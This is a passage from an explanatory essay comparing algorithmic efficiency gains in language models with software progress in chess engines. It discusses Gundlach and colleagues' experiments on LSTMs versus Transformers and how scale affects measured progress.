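Language models also need less computation for a fixed capability than they used to, although researchers usually measure the compute used to train them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the fall at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or a halving every eight months. In the chess comparisons, the compute needed for play halved every 1.2 to 3.5 years.

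Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the improvements behind the 22,000-fold fall. They trained small models with and without various improvements and compared how much computation each model needed to reach the same quality. Together, the improvements reduced computation by a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate reductions. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested brought the total to about 76.

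Most of the missing savings seem to appear only in large training runs. One improvement was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use. When Gundlach and colleagues raised the target quality, which takes more training to reach, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

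Extending this trend to the large training runs of 2023 gives a total saving in computation of 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of the saving comes from two changes that help more as training runs get larger, the switch to Transformers and a better division of computation between larger networks and more text. The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, so the 3,360-fold estimate depends on a very long extrapolation.

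Christiano's third factor in chess, software adapted to bigger computers, is the same kind of effect. In both fields, the measured rate of software progress depends on the size of the computer and on the old system used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a recent type of Transformer improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs because training runs keep growing, but that its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

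Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have cut the computing needed for small training runs only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of Moore's law. In chess, small machines have gained much more from software. Carlini matched the tuned Stockfish on the Pentium Pro against the 1996 Crafty on a modern processor, and Stockfish won 78 games, drew 17 and lost 5. Thirty years of better software therefore outweighed thirty years of faster chips, although Stockfish used a network that its developers had trained on modern computers.

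If software gains depend on scale, a slowdown in hardware progress would also slow software progress. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility for language models, where researchers may not notice a good method until they try it in a large training run. Chess programmers depend less on hardware. They need many computers to play test games and train networks, but they can run the improved program on a small one.

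### Why games may be a poor guide to other software

The rules of chess do not change, so a program from 1994 can play one from 2021, and "the same strength" has a definite meaning. In most other work, people ask for more as their tools improve. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use coding agents. One wants fewer errors on tasks of a fixed length, a bounded goal that systems using little computation will eventually meet. The other wants the agent to complete longer and longer tasks, a goal with no obvious limit. People may therefore use more computation even as last year's tasks come to need less.

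Game programs can also produce their own training data. KataGo learned from games against itself, and a more efficient method could produce more or better games with the same amount of computing. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and part of their progress comes from choosing that text better. The effect of better text is hard to measure because the usual error score depends on the text used for testing, and Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on it.

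A computer can record the exact result of a game without human judgment. Stockfish's developers can therefore detect a gain of 2 Elo points by playing tens of thousands of games, and many gains of that size add up. An equally small improvement in the quality of an essay or a medical diagnosis would be very hard to detect. Chess is therefore a better guide to work that a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, than to work of that kind.
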